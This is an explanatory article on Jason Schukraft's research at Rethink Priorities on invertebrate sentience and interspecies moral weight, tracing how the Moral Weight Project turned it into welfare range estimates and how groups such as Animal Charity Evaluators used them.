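# Jason Schukraft's influence on Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project and its work on digital minds

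## What did Schukraft's research of 2019 and 2020 propose?

Jason Schukraft worked as a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a non-academic research organisation in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and effort to wherever they do the most good. He was on the four-person team that studied invertebrates there, and in 2020 he wrote a series of reports on how to compare the moral importance of different species. In May 2021 the organisation launched the Moral Weight Project, led by the philosopher Bob Fischer, which turned this research into numerical estimates. Its staff later asked related questions about digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be conscious or otherwise matter morally for their own sake.

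A charity that spends its money on hens rather than shrimp has made a judgement about what each animal's suffering is worth, usually without writing it down. That judgement depends on whether shrimp feel anything and, if they do, how much their feelings matter. In 2019, Schukraft and his colleagues worked on whether animals feel, and in 2020 he turned to how much their feelings matter.

### The invertebrate work of 2019

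The 2019 project was about sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Rethink Priorities credited the idea to Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, who had written in a 2017 report that a large reference work collecting the scattered science on consciousness would be useful. The team set out to build one.

Schukraft wrote the opening essay, with contributions from Peter Hurford, Max Carpendale and Marcus A. Davis. In it, he uses inference to the best explanation to address how anyone could know that a nonhuman is in pain. When I cut my hand, I cry out, pull it away and bandage it. Other people do the same, and the simplest explanation is that they hurt as I do, unless other evidence defeats that explanation, such as a radio receiver where the brain should be. The same reasoning extends to animals, but it is less certain because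 nobody knows how much similarity to expect. For example, an insect with a hard exoskeleton can't grimace, so the absence of a grimace is no evidence either way. And if conscious experience has no effects on the physical world, as some philosophers hold, behaviour is poor evidence of pain in anyone.

Rethink Priorities' *Invertebrate Sentience Table* covers 53 features across 18 groups of organisms. The features include anatomical ones, such as having nociceptors (cells that detect harmful stimuli), as well as learning, navigation and responses to drugs. Twelve of the groups are invertebrates, among them honey bees, crabs, octopuses and a nematode worm. The other six, included for comparison, are cows, chickens, humans, plants, protists and prokaryotes. For each pairing of feature and group, the researchers looked for studies and, where they found direct evidence, chose one of four verdicts,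 from "likely no" (a credence of 0–25% that the group has the feature) to "likely yes" (75–100%). Another column records whether humans can do the same thing unconsciously, since a behaviour that people perform without awareness is weak evidence of awareness in other animals.

Some of the evidence is striking. Crayfish that have received electric shocks start to avoid light, even when the shocks had nothing to do with light, and a drug that treats anxiety in humans stops them from avoiding it. But a whole group got credit for a feature if a single species had it, which is generous for a group as large as spiders, with about 45,000 species. The table also has no evidence on 43.6% of the features across the twelve invertebrate groups, according to Rethink Priorities' *Next steps in invertebrate welfare*.

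Daniela R. Waldhorn wrote the post that presents the table. She, Schukraft, Carpendale, Hurford and Davis built the database, and six other people contributed research. The design allowed for adding non-biological entities, such as machines, later. In *Why I'm focusing on invertebrate sentience*, Carpendale wrote that he thought digital sentience was the more important question but invertebrates were a more tractable place to start.

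According to Schukraft's summary of the findings, octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are clearly the best invertebrate candidates for consciousness. The evidence is intriguing for crabs, shrimp and their relatives, and for social insects such as ants and bees. It is much weaker for jellyfish, earthworms and roundworms, and there is basically no reason to think plants or microbes are sentient. Rethink Priorities estimated that effective altruists gave invertebrates between 0.27% and 0.71% of what they spent on animals, and recommended increasing that share, mostly to fund more research.

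The team's members disagreed, so they did not publish a set of probabilities at the time. Waldhorn, Davis and colleagues described the disagreement some months after the project ended. Davis and Hurford gave numbers for each group, with many warnings. Waldhorn gave a ranking in words, and Schukraft refused to give any figures. He thought a score for one species of fruit fly was of little use when any real intervention would affect insects at large, and he worried that numbers would put off the biologists whose help the field needed. He also expected readers to take the figures out of context: "caveats don't fit into spreadsheets." His next project, on moral weight, nevertheless led to numerical estimates.

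One of Schukraft's arguments leads directly to the Moral Weight Project. Even if we knew that social insects have a 25% chance of being sentient and birds a 95% chance, we couldn't choose between helping insects and helping birds without knowing roughly how many days of insect life a day of bird life is worth.

### Capacity for welfare and moral status

The Moral Weight Series of 2020 addresses that missing exchange rate. Schukraft began by distinguishing two ways, which he thought people constantly confused, that one animal could matter more than another.

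Capacity for welfare is how good or bad an individual's life can go, as opposed to how it actually goes. He defined it as the whole distance between the best and the worst welfare open to the individual, and he considered it at a single time. (Over a lifetime, a tortoise would pile up more welfare than a mouse simply by living longer.) Moral status is the degree to which an individual's welfare counts morally. The two combine in what he called status-adjusted welfare:

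status-adjusted welfare = moral status × amount of welfare

Here moral status is a number between 0 and 1. Things that don't matter in themselves, such as coffee mugs, have a status of 0. If a hen gains ten units of welfare and has a status of 0.5, the gain counts as five units.

Philosophers dispute whether that multiplier ever takes a value between 0 and 1. Unitarianism is the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Peter Singer, its best-known defender, holds that pains of the same intensity and duration are equally bad in a human and in a mouse. On this view, every sentient creature has a status of 1, so status-adjusted welfare is the same as welfare. On the hierarchical view, which Shelly Kagan defends, the same amount of welfare counts for more in a creature of higher status, and status depends on capacities such as abstract thought, long-term planning and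 self-awareness.

Kagan uses an example to argue for discounting animals' welfare. Suppose a mouse's welfare can reach at most 10 and a human's 100, and compare a mouse at 9 with a human at 10. The mouse is doing nearly as well as a mouse can, while the human's life is going badly. Yet anyone who counts welfare equally and gives priority to the worse off must help the mouse first. Kagan finds this impossible to take seriously, so he discounts the mouse's welfare. Tatjana Višak also finds the result odd, but she concludes that the theories of welfare that put mice so far below humans are at fault.

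Schukraft told a reader that he had little sympathy for the hierarchical view, but that enough thoughtful people held it that he would not dismiss it. He also thought the disagreement mattered less in practice than it seemed. Singer grants that a human dying of cancer probably suffers more than a mouse dying of it, because humans anticipate and remember more. So the mental traits that Kagan thinks raise an animal's status are ones that Singer thinks raise its capacity for welfare, and both would consider much the same traits when dividing up a budget. Schukraft warned against letting capacity for welfare itself raise an animal's status, since that would count the same advantage twice.

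How much the capacity for welfare varies between species depends on what welfare is, and philosophers group theories of welfare into three families. On objective list theories, welfare consists of having certain goods, such as friendship, knowledge, virtue and pleasure. Many animals can't have some of these goods. Octopuses live alone and plausibly never have friends, and if virtue requires moral agency, fish can't be virtuous. These theories therefore tend to give humans the greatest capacity for welfare.

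On desire-fulfilment theories, welfare is the degree to which an individual gets what it wants. Some philosophers infer that humans have a greater capacity for welfare than other animals because human desires are more numerous and complex. Schukraft wasn't convinced, because a honey bee might want to visit each flower in a meadow, and a praying mantis might want to mate more strongly than any human has ever wanted anything. It is also unclear whether having more satisfied desires makes a life better. Derek Parfit gives the example of an addict who craves a drug every few minutes and always gets it.

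Hedonism, the view that welfare consists only of pleasure and pain, gives the least clear answer. Intelligence can make pain worse through dread and memory, but it can also make pain easier to bear. A person having a painful medical procedure knows why it is happening and that it will end, while a dog at the vet knows neither. Less intelligent animals might even have evolved stronger pains because they need a stronger signal to learn from, in which case humans would feel the mildest pain on average. Schukraft set these considerations aside because they concern what animals usually feel, whereas capacity concerns what they could feel. He argued that emotional complexity widens the range of welfare by adding new kinds of suffering and joy to the physical kind. A reader replied that complex experiences need not be more intense. That seems right, and having more kinds of experience doesn't by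 itself show that a simpler creature's pain is less intense. Schukraft concluded cautiously that most plausible theories imply that capacity differs between species, but that none of them gives the size of the difference.

If capacity is how well a life can go, we also need to know which possibilities to allow. Schukraft restricted the concept to the normal range of variation among typical members of the species. A pig confined for life in a gestation crate, a stall too narrow to turn round in, would have a very low capacity if we allowed only what will actually happen to her, yet her confinement is bad because she could be living so much better. If we allowed anything imaginable, her capacity would be vast, since a god might give her a superintelligent mind, or genetic engineers might breed a pig with pleasures thousands of times stronger than any animal has had, but this would tell us nothing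 about how to treat the pigs that exist.

### Two ways to measure

In Rethink Priorities' 2020 report on measurement, Schukraft compared two methods. The holistic method asks people, ideally experts, for trade-offs directly, such as how many salmon they would let die to save a thousand turkeys. In Kagan's version, you decide how much of your own life you would give up for an extra life as another animal. He wouldn't give up one day to live a whole life as a fly, and since a human life is more than 28,000 days long, he infers that a fly's life holds less than a ten-thousandth of the welfare in a person's. Schukraft pointed out that this mixes up welfare with lifespan. A fruit fly lives about 30 days, so Kagan's refusal implies only that a fly's day holds less than a thirtieth of the welfare in a human's day.

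People had already tried asking the public. The blogger Scott Alexander surveyed 50 respondents in March 2019, and a commenter called Tibbar repeated the exercise with 263. These are the median numbers of animals that each group judged equal in value to one human:

| Animal | Alexander (n=50) | Tibbar (n=263) |
|---|---|---|
| Lobsters | 4,000 | 60 |
| Chickens | 500 | 25 |
| Cows | 50 | 3 |
| Pigs | 35 | 5 |
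| Elephants | 7 | 1 |
| Chimpanzees | 5 | 2 |

The two surveys differ by a factor of 20 on chickens and nearly 70 on lobsters, and their results conflict on whether a pig is worth more than a cow. Rethink Priorities then ran its own survey of 490 people to find out why, and the answers varied enormously. Many respondents valued every animal equally with a human. Many others considered human life infinitely more valuable, or beyond comparison, and some of those in between valued animals quadrillions of times less than humans. The researchers found two natural ways to analyse the data, one of which supported Alexander's figures and the other Tibbar's. An earlier telephone survey of a thousand Americans, by the economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, had implied that one human's suffering equals that of about 11,500 farm animals.

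Schukraft also objected that experts might agree with one another and still be wrong. People favour animals with fur and big eyes over animals with scales or six legs. In one survey, respondents mostly accepted killing mice and rats for research or pest control but objected to killing them for food, almost certainly because eating them seems disgusting. A person might choose to be a marlin over a chimpanzee because they like swimming. An all-things-considered judgement doesn't include the reasoning behind it, so no one can find the bias and remove it. He accepted such judgements as a stopgap for organisations without thousands of hours to spend, and thought one could combine them with a better method so long as the better method got more weight.

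That better method, in his view, was the atomistic one, which breaks the question into parts and answers them separately. It has three steps.

1. Go through the philosophical literature and list the traits that might determine capacity for welfare or moral status, without betting on any single theory. A trait's weight depends on how much it matters within each theory and on how probable each theory is.
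2. Find proxies, measurable traits that serve as evidence of what we can't measure directly, and weight those too. Tool use might stand in for general intelligence, for example.
3. Search the scientific literature and score each kind of animal on each proxy.

Schukraft envisioned a table of about 30 features by about 30 orders of animals, an order being a broad grouping such as the primates. By his count, humans exploit animals from at least 33 orders in large numbers. Organisations could consult the table informally, or an algorithm could use it to estimate comparative value, with a range of uncertainty on every input. He estimated that the project would take 5,000 to 7,000 person-hours, and he expected finding good proxies alone to take many hundreds. The invertebrate table, which has about as many cells, took roughly 2,000 hours, judging by the weekly hours that Waldhorn and colleagues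 report.

### The obstacles he foresaw

Schukraft listed the difficulties from least to most serious, starting with the choice of taxonomic rank. Grouping animals by order keeps the table small but puts humans and lemurs in the same row. If the table went by species, most of it would be empty because there are too few studies.

Schukraft also discussed problems with the proxies themselves. Pigeons beat humans at recognising rotated symbols, a task taken from a standard IQ test, but nobody concludes from this that pigeons are more intelligent. Neuron counts are easier to work with, but he thought them unpromising as a measure of moral importance. Even with good proxies, very different animals are hard to compare. Dusky titi monkeys are clever about keeping a mate and baboons about dominance hierarchies, so it may make no sense to ask which is smarter. The research field is also young and small,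 and journals probably prefer papers that report surprising animal behaviour.

Schukraft worried most about the weights, because they can change the ranking of two animals even when the facts about them stay the same. In a comparison borrowed from the philosopher Jean Kazez, with invented scores, a crow gets 8 for intelligence and 4 for sociability, and a wolf gets 5 and 8. The crow wins 6.8 to 5.9 if intelligence has 70% of the weight, but the wolf wins 7.1 to 5.2 if it has 30%. The weights also have to account for how the traits are measured and how they interact. If intelligence has five proxies in the table and sociability has two, equal weights would count intelligence several times over. Some traits may matter only in combination, so that caring for one's young counts for more in a cow than in a bee if cows have more choice about it. A commenter added that there is no particular reason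 to add the scores up linearly.

Schukraft concluded that accurate single weights were probably out of reach and that it would be more honest to give each feature a range. But the ranges might be so wide that the method would permit almost any trade-off between species, and he wrote that a project with that result would be "almost useless." He still recommended the work, arguing that charities make these trade-offs every day and that even a small reduction in uncertainty could improve them.

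Another commenter saw a deeper problem. Chickens can't tell us how happy they are, so the commenter asked how we could ever check whether their capacity for happiness is a tenth of ours or a hundredth. Schukraft answered that we know a good deal about what babies feel, even though they can't tell us either. That is a fair reply to someone who doubts there can be any evidence about creatures that can't speak, but it doesn't provide the scale the commenter had asked for. Schukraft gave a better answer by pointing to a particular proxy and showing how one might investigate it.

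### A test case: the experience of time

The proxy concerned how fast time seems to pass. If a honey bee lives through more subjective moments in a minute than a cow does, then a minute of equally intense pain may be worse for the bee. In his report on the subject, which Rethink Priorities published in July 2020, Schukraft put the chance that there are morally relevant differences of this kind at about 70%, with songbirds and honey bees among the animals that likely suffer more per minute, all else equal. A companion report, *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?*, examined a possible measure, the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady. Scientists have measured it in more than 70 species, with results from about 7 flashes a second to about 200. The rate is around 60 for humans, 87 for chickens and 200 for honey bees. Schukraft had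 guessed in his exchange with the commenter that there was a 30% chance the measure tracks subjective time under the best conditions. He raised this to about 40% in the finished report, but kept it below even odds because the little experimental evidence there is counts against the link and evolution could explain the differences in eyesight without it. In his research summary on the subjective experience of time, he called the whole area "quite speculative." The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has since disputed the premise in *Welfare and felt duration*, arguing that a pain isn't worse for its bearer merely because it seems to last longer. Rethink Priorities published a further report, on how intense the pleasures and pains of different species can be, as the fifth in the series.

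## What did the Moral Weight Project take from it, and what did it change?

Rethink Priorities said the Moral Weight Project "extended and implemented" the research programme of Schukraft's 2020 reports. The published credits support this, though they credit him more for the project's concepts and method than for its numbers. In Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table*, which presents the project's review of animal traits, Fischer thanks Schukraft and Adam Shriver "for much of the conceptual work behind the project." In January 2023, Gaffney, Lavery and colleagues published the method in a journal article, *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons*. Schukraft, who had moved to Open Philanthropy, was one of the eight authors. According to the statement of contributions, he and Fischer helped conceive the method, and Fischer wrote the first draft.

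The project also led to a book, Fischer's *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024). Fischer explains in the preface that he is the editor because he led the project, and that the contributors aren't all joint authors because some of them deserve credit for particular contributions, so the chapter bylines are good evidence of who did what. Schukraft is first author of the chapter on differences in the intensity of valenced experience (experience that feels good or bad), which shares its title with his fifth report. He wrote the chapter on the unreliability of intuitions with Travis Timmerman and Fischer, and he is the last of ten authors on the methodology chapter. He is not an author of the chapter that gives the estimates, which Laura Duffy led.

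Fischer and Timmerman wrote the chapter that defines welfare ranges. Its section on "the modal force of 'can'" asks which possibilities count when we consider how well an animal can fare. Schukraft had raised the same question in 2020 and answered that only the normal variation within a species counts. According to the *Moral Weight Explainer*, an unsigned guide to the project, the team decided not to count every logically possible experience, because a mouse and a human might then have identical ranges. It counted only the experiences an animal could realistically have, given its biology and psychology. That is close to Schukraft's answer, but the chapter's byline doesn't show that he supplied it.

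### Scoring the animals

The project followed the order of Schukraft's atomistic method, from theory to proxies to evidence. It assumed hedonism, so it focused on how intense an animal's best and worst feelings can be. Nobody can measure that directly, so the team asked what such feelings are for. The three main theories are that they signal what is good or bad for the animal, that they let it compare options on a common scale, and that they help it learn. The team looked for traits connected with those functions and found more than 90, including parental care, anxiety-like behaviour and reversal learning, which is the ability to switch to a new behaviour when the old one is no longer rewarded.

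It then looked for these traits in 11 kinds of farmed animal: four vertebrates (chickens, pigs, salmon and carp) and seven invertebrates (octopuses, bees, silkworms, black soldier flies, crabs, crayfish and shrimp). The finished table has roughly as many cells as the one Schukraft had imagined, but it covers far more traits and far fewer animals. It is also organized by species, which he had expected to leave most cells empty, so reviewers who found nothing on a species searched its family and then its order. They aimed to spend an hour on each pairing of trait and animal and often spent two or three.

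The verdict scale comes from the 2019 invertebrate table. It runs from "likely no" to "likely yes", with "unknown" for cases where nobody had published anything relevant. A first check showed that reviewers had held pigs to a stricter standard than honey bees on transitive inference (working out that A beats C because A beats B and B beats C), so the team changed the pigs' verdict from "lean no" to "lean yes". In a second check, new reviewers reassessed 15% of the traits for each animal. They changed a few unknowns to "lean yes" but never turned a yes into a no or the reverse.

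The review reached very few negative verdicts and left many unknowns, especially for invertebrates and for emotional traits. Rethink Priorities thought this was partly because academics choose to study questions likely to give positive results, which are easier to publish.

### From scores to welfare ranges

The published method and the one behind the estimates differ most in how they set the weights. Gaffney and colleagues suggested the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers questionnaires over at least two rounds and sees an anonymous summary of the answers after each round. A computer would then run at least 10,000 simulations, each drawing one expert's weights and one published study per proxy. The spread of the results would show how much the experts disagreed and how much the studies' findings differed.

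For the 2023 estimates, the team gave the proxies it was highly confident about five times the weight of the others, as Duffy explains in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*. This ratio is a single guess used in every run, which is simpler than the range Schukraft had wanted for each feature.

The simulation uses the Monte Carlo method, which makes repeated random draws to show how uncertain inputs affect a result. For each animal, a program goes through the proxies and randomly draws a yes or a no for each one. If the verdict on a proxy is "likely yes", the program picks a probability between 75% and 100% and uses it for the draw. It then adds up the yeses, applies a formula and divides the result by the human score, which assumes that humans have every proxy. Repeating this 10,000 times gives a distribution instead of a single number.

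The project counts an "unknown" as a no in every run, even though the table defines it as a 50% credence. Gaffney and colleagues had discussed two other options, leaving gaps out or filling them with the other animal's value in the comparison. In their example, an animal scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on three proxies and has no score on a fourth. Leaving out the gap gives an average of 0.3, whereas counting it as zero gives 0.225. The project's choice therefore lowers the estimates for little-studied animals.

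The team couldn't agree on one correct formula, so it used several. According to the *Moral Weight Explainer*, some models count all the proxies, one leaves out social traits, and others emphasise pleasure and pain. Two of them cube the total, which exaggerates differences. An animal with half the human total gets a range of 0.5 from simple addition but 0.125 from cubing. A ninth model uses only the number of neurons. All nine got equal weight. Rethink Priorities also built models that it left out, including a quantitative one with too little data and an equality model that critics might have accused of favouring animals.

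Two further adjustments drew directly on the work of 2019 and 2020. The first was for the experience of time. Duffy used a 28% probability that flicker-fusion frequency matters to an animal's welfare range. That is Schukraft's 70% chance that morally relevant differences in this experience exist, multiplied by his 40% chance that the frequency tracks them, and no other number in the estimates comes so clearly from him. If we treat the adjustment as a simple expected value and use the frequencies in Schukraft's report, it raises a chicken's range by about 13% and a honey bee's by about 65%.

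The second adjustment was for the chance that the animal isn't sentient. It started from the judgements that Davis, Waldhorn and Hurford (now Peter Wildeford) had given after the invertebrate project. Duffy converted Waldhorn's verbal ranking into numbers, so that "probably yes" became 65–90%. Schukraft had refused to give figures, so his view isn't in the average. The program raised the probability for an animal that had more of the relevant traits than operate unconsciously in humans, and lowered it for an animal that had fewer. The 2019 estimates didn't cover fish, so carp and salmon started with the figures for crabs. The median probability of sentience was 90% for chickens and 33% for carp.

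### The assumptions

Schukraft had wanted a list of traits that didn't depend on any single theory of welfare, and he had left open whether some animals have a lower moral status than others. The project adopted four assumptions to make its task manageable.

Utilitarianism is the view that we should produce as much total welfare as possible, so utilitarians may add up gains across individuals. A small improvement for each of many hens can then outweigh a large one for a single person. Accepting this view affects how people may use the estimates, but not the estimates themselves.

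Unitarianism removes moral status from the calculation, so an animal's moral weight is its capacity for welfare. Someone who shares Kagan's hierarchical view would have to discount the published figures further. Rethink Priorities accepts that this would be reasonable if unitarianism were false, but considers the hierarchical view very hard to defend.

Under hedonism, friendship and knowledge don't add to welfare in themselves, and a trait such as social bonding matters only as evidence of how intense an animal's feelings can be. This favors animals, because theories that count such goods separately tend to give humans the greatest capacity for welfare. In *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates*, Rethink Priorities argued that a different theory would probably change the gap between humans and animals by a factor of less than ten, since pleasure and pain make up much of welfare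 on any plausible view. It later estimated that the animals' figures would likely fall by about two thirds, which would lower the published median for chickens from 0.33 to about 0.11.

The project also disagreed with Schukraft's argument that emotional complexity widens an animal's range. Fischer thought that if hedonism is true, the intensity of feelings probably matters and their variety doesn't. He still counted evidence of a broad emotional life, partly because he thought feeling pain and shame together might be worse than feeling pain alone.

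The last assumption, valence symmetry, is that an animal's worst state is as far below neutral as its best state is above it. This assumption affects the conversion into human terms but not the width of the range.

The project also changed two definitions. It renamed Schukraft's capacity for welfare at a single time the "welfare range", and used "capacity for welfare" to mean that range multiplied by lifespan. An animal with half the human range that lives for 10 years has a sixteenth of the capacity of a human who lives for 80. The project also redefined the top of the human range as the average welfare of an average person in full health, which is well below the best a person can feel. Fischer chose this level because health economists measure the benefits of treatments against a year of healthy life.

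### The estimates

Rethink Priorities published its results in January 2023. The figures below are for five of the 11 species, with the human range set at 1. They include the adjustments for the experience of time and the probability of sentience.

| Animal | Median | Interval (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
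| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

The median for chickens means roughly that a chicken's best and worst feelings are a third as intense as a human's, after a discount for the chance that chickens feel nothing. It doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person. As a rough check, dividing the medians by the probabilities of sentience removes the discount and gives about 0.37 for chickens and 0.27 for carp. Most of the gap between them in the table therefore comes from doubt about whether fish feel anything.

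The intervals are very wide. The one for shrimp runs from zero to more than a human's range, which looks like the result that Schukraft had said would make the method almost useless. But much of the width comes from the neuron-count model. In Duffy's simulations, the interval for chickens runs from 0.002 to 0.856 with that model and from 0.086 to 0.892 without it, while the median hardly changes. Schukraft had thought neuron counts unpromising. Rethink Priorities was also sceptical of them, and described the weight it gave them as a compromise with what others in the effective altruism community believed. Even without that model, the interval for chickens spans a factor of about ten, and none of these intervals accounts for the possibility that the whole method is wrong.

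Fischer called the numbers placeholders and was more willing to defend some broader claims. Assuming that hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, he estimated a 65% chance that the welfare ranges of humans and the vertebrates studied are within a factor of ten of one another, and a 60% chance that the invertebrates' ranges are within a factor of 100 of those of the nonhuman vertebrates.

When Rethink Priorities announced the book, Fischer wrote that the basic methodology hadn't changed. The models had changed, though, and the book's contributors gave 60% of the weight to a simple additive model, 30% to a neurophysiological model and 10% to the equality model, which the team had left out in 2023.

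### From a hen to a healthy year of human life

Charities that work on human health often measure their results in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. Averting one DALY is equivalent to giving someone an extra year of life in full health. Rethink Priorities used an example with made-up figures to show how a welfare range converts an animal's gain into the same unit. In the example, a hen's welfare range is 10% of a human's. She is half as badly off as she could be in a conventional cage, and a quarter as badly off as she could be in an aviary (an indoor system without cages).

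Give humans a range of 100 units, from −50 to 50. The hen's range is then 10 units, from −5 to 5. She is at −2.5 in the cage and −1.25 in the aviary, so the move gains her 1.25 units. A year of full human health is worth 50 units, and the calculation is:

1.25 ÷ 50 = 0.025 DALYs per hen per year

At that rate, moving 40 hens for a year does as much good as one extra year of healthy human life. If we replace the invented 10% with the published median of 0.332, it takes about 12 hens. The other two inputs matter just as much, but the project didn't estimate them. It left the question of how badly off hens are to later work.

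Rethink Priorities also tried the example with asymmetric ranges, from 0 to 100 for humans and from −9 to 1 for hens, which keeps the hen's range at 10% of the human one. A quarter of the hen's negative range is 2.25 units and a year of full health is worth 100, so the move is worth 0.0225 DALYs. The published text gives 0.225, apparently by mistake. The result barely changes because the two asymmetries nearly cancel out. If only the hen's range is asymmetric and humans range from −50 to 50, the same move is worth 0.045 DALYs, almost twice the original figure.

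### Who has used the numbers

Rethink Priorities built a calculator that makes this conversion for farm reforms and lets users enter their own view of how lopsided an animal's range is. Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained* presented the estimates to animal advocates. Gaffney and colleagues thanked Open Philanthropy and Rethink Priorities for "facilitating and funding" their work, but funding research on a method doesn't show that a funder uses the results to choose grants.

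Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which recommends charities to donors, is the clearest case of an organisation using the numbers to set priorities. An undated spreadsheet scores groups of animals by how much good a charity might do for them. One column, labelled as Rethink Priorities' results for ACE, lists pigs at 1, chickens at 0.639, shrimp at 0.059 and silkworms at 0.003. These figures are higher than the published medians, but the ratio of chickens to pigs is almost the same, so the scale seems to be relative to pigs instead of humans. ACE also applied the figures to animals outside the study, using the pig's for cows, dogs and horses, and the carp's for all wild animals.

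ACE then averaged each figure with its own team's estimate and with an "egalitarian factor" that is 1 for every animal. This raises shrimp from 0.059 to 0.38 and silkworms from 0.003 to 0.34. After a further rescaling, a pig counts for seven times as much as a silkworm, compared with more than 300 times in the original figures. The final score also depends on the number of animals, how badly they live, how neglected they are and how easy they are to help. Farmed fish score 5.2 out of 7 and farmed pigs score 4.4.

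## Do the comparisons between species survive the objections to them?

### Neuron counts

The figures ACE and others use would be very different if they were proportional to the number of neurons in each animal's brain. Rethink Priorities gives the averages as 86 billion for a human and 220 million for a chicken, a ratio of about 390 to one. A chicken's welfare range would then be about 0.0026 of a human's. The Moral Weight Project's median for chickens is 0.332, roughly 130 times higher.

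In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, the project's full report on the subject, Shriver compares raising the welfare of ten humans by two points each with doing the same for 5,000 chickens. The humans gain 20 units. Shriver puts the chickens' gain, weighted by neurons, at 12.82 units and concludes that the humans come first, but this figure omits the two points per bird. The correct figure is 25.64, slightly more than the humans' gain. Using the project's median instead of the neuron weighting raises the chickens' gain to 3,320 units.

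The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested neuron counts as a rough heuristic for moral weight. Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* reports that, on his figures, humanity outweighs all farmed animals by thirty to one. The heuristic is attractive partly because scientists can count neurons, and the counts mostly put familiar animals in the order people expect: humans, chimpanzees, dogs, chickens, flies. But using neuron counts as a proxy also requires a reason to think they track moral weight. People usually argue that more neurons make an animal more intelligent, or that they give it more or stronger experience.

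Carl Shulman, who writes on effective altruism, has argued for the link with experience by imagining several conscious brains joined into one. He guessed that the collective mind would have at least the same order of consciousness and moral weight as the separate minds. If so, a large brain might count for as much as many small ones.

A reader of Schukraft's work developed the idea by imagining that someone copies a person's brain and wires both brains to the same body. Two brains would feel twice as much, but they would also send twice the signal to the muscles, and the body would overreact. Evolution could correct this by weakening the feelings or the body's response to them. So a brain equivalent to N copies might have anywhere from one to N times the original intensity. The reader proposed the square root of N as a middle value but admitted that this was very speculative. With a human-to-chicken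 ratio of 390, it would put chickens at about 0.05 times human intensity.

Schukraft replied that big brains aren't collections of little brains, because their parts are highly specialised. He had also found no neuroscience papers suggesting that the number of neurons determines how intense a feeling is. He added that human consciousness is unified, so a region that could be conscious on its own needn't be a separate subject inside a whole brain. But he thought it plausible that patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated contain two subjects and count double. The reader asked what happens if the surgeon cuts only 1% of the connection, or half of it. Schukraft thought that how much cutting creates a second subject was an empirical question, but this assumes that subjects come in whole numbers, which the reader doubted.

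Shriver's report gives more detailed reasons for doubt. What a brain can process depends on its wiring and how fast its neurons fire, as well as how many neurons it has. Many neurons have little to do with feeling, such as those that run a large body, and elephants have three times as many neurons as humans. The evidence from brain scans is mixed. One study found that people with a thicker cortex in certain regions were more sensitive to pain, but chronic pain is usually associated with a loss of volume in pain-related regions. In 2013, researchers trained an algorithm to recognise physical pain from scans with over 90% accuracy, and it had to use decreases in activity in some areas as well as increases in others.

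Shriver also imagines a small network in which a chain of five neurons replaces one direct connection. Each neuron in the chain always triggers the next, so the network behaves exactly as before but has 62.5% more neurons. It is hard to believe that the change makes the network matter 62.5% more. The example shows that the number of neurons can't matter independently of what they do, though it doesn't show that extra neurons in living animals are idle, since real brains prune redundant neurons, as Shriver grants.

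Shriver concluded that neuron counts should be one of many factors in estimates of moral weight, and that economists who currently give animals no weight would do better to use neuron counts. In the 2023 estimates, neuron counts made up a ninth of the weighting.

### How intense an animal's feelings can be

Schukraft addressed intensity in the fifth report of Rethink Priorities' series. He distinguished an animal's possible range, between the best and worst experiences it could have, from its characteristic range, which covers the experiences common in its species. For example, pigs and chickens might both be able to feel anything from −100 to 100, but pigs usually stay between −90 and 90 and chickens between −10 and 10. If moving an animal one point outside its usual range costs ten times as much as moving it one point inside, money will usually do more good for pigs, even though their possible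 ranges are the same.

He then considered how intense feelings could have evolved to be. The activist Matt Ball has written that insects, if they feel anything, feel only "the palest hint of a feeling." Schukraft answered that feelings evolved because they motivate animals, and that a barely perceptible pain would motivate them poorly. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has explored the opposite idea, that a few active pain neurons could feel like the worst thing in the world to an animal with a tiny brain. Schukraft found little evidence for this. Extreme pain also incapacitates, so an animal that felt nothing milder would make poor decisions.

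These arguments rule out only the extremes, and Schukraft's other evolutionary considerations point in different directions. Highly social animals may have evolved worse pain because crying out brings help. Short-lived animals have less time to benefit from learning what to avoid, so they may have evolved to be less sensitive to pain. Larvae may have a narrower range of pain intensity than adults for the same reason, which matters for black soldier flies because farmers kill them before adulthood.

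Intelligence has mixed effects too. In experiments, people who are better at ignoring irrelevant information are less sensitive to pain, which suggests that animals with little control over their attention might suffer more. But people also judge pains they consider unjust to be more severe, and an animal with no sense of justice would not have this reaction. The philosopher Sahar Akhtar suggests that the worst-off animals may be those with enough awareness of time to dread pain but not enough to look forward to its end. Schukraft thought this plausibly described many birds and mammals.

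His firmest conclusion was that other mammals probably have ranges roughly like ours, because their emotional systems resemble ours in both brain and behaviour. One reader doubted this and suggested that sloths, for example, might live in something like permanent torpor. Ranges can differ despite similar brains and behaviour, but the difference could go either way, so the objection mainly justifies a wider margin of error.

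Another reader challenged the argument from motivation, arguing that a deer avoids being eaten if it fears wolves more than it loves berries, and that this would still hold if all its feelings were a tenth as intense. Schukraft's report had partly anticipated this. It would be strange, he wrote, for someone in extreme pain to have no motivation to escape it, and we would call a desperate aversion to mild pain pathological. But these examples come from humans, whose range of feeling includes extreme pain, so they don't show how an animal with a fainter range would behave. In his reply to the reader, Schukraft accepted as a serious possibility the view that only the relative strength of feelings matters to motivation, and said that his own view wasn't settled. If that view is right, his case against faint feelings in insects loses its main support, though this wouldn't show that their feelings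 are faint.

The same reader proposed that animals with more decisions to make need more levels of feeling, and therefore a wider range. Schukraft answered that evolution could instead divide the same range more finely, and suspected this would be more efficient.

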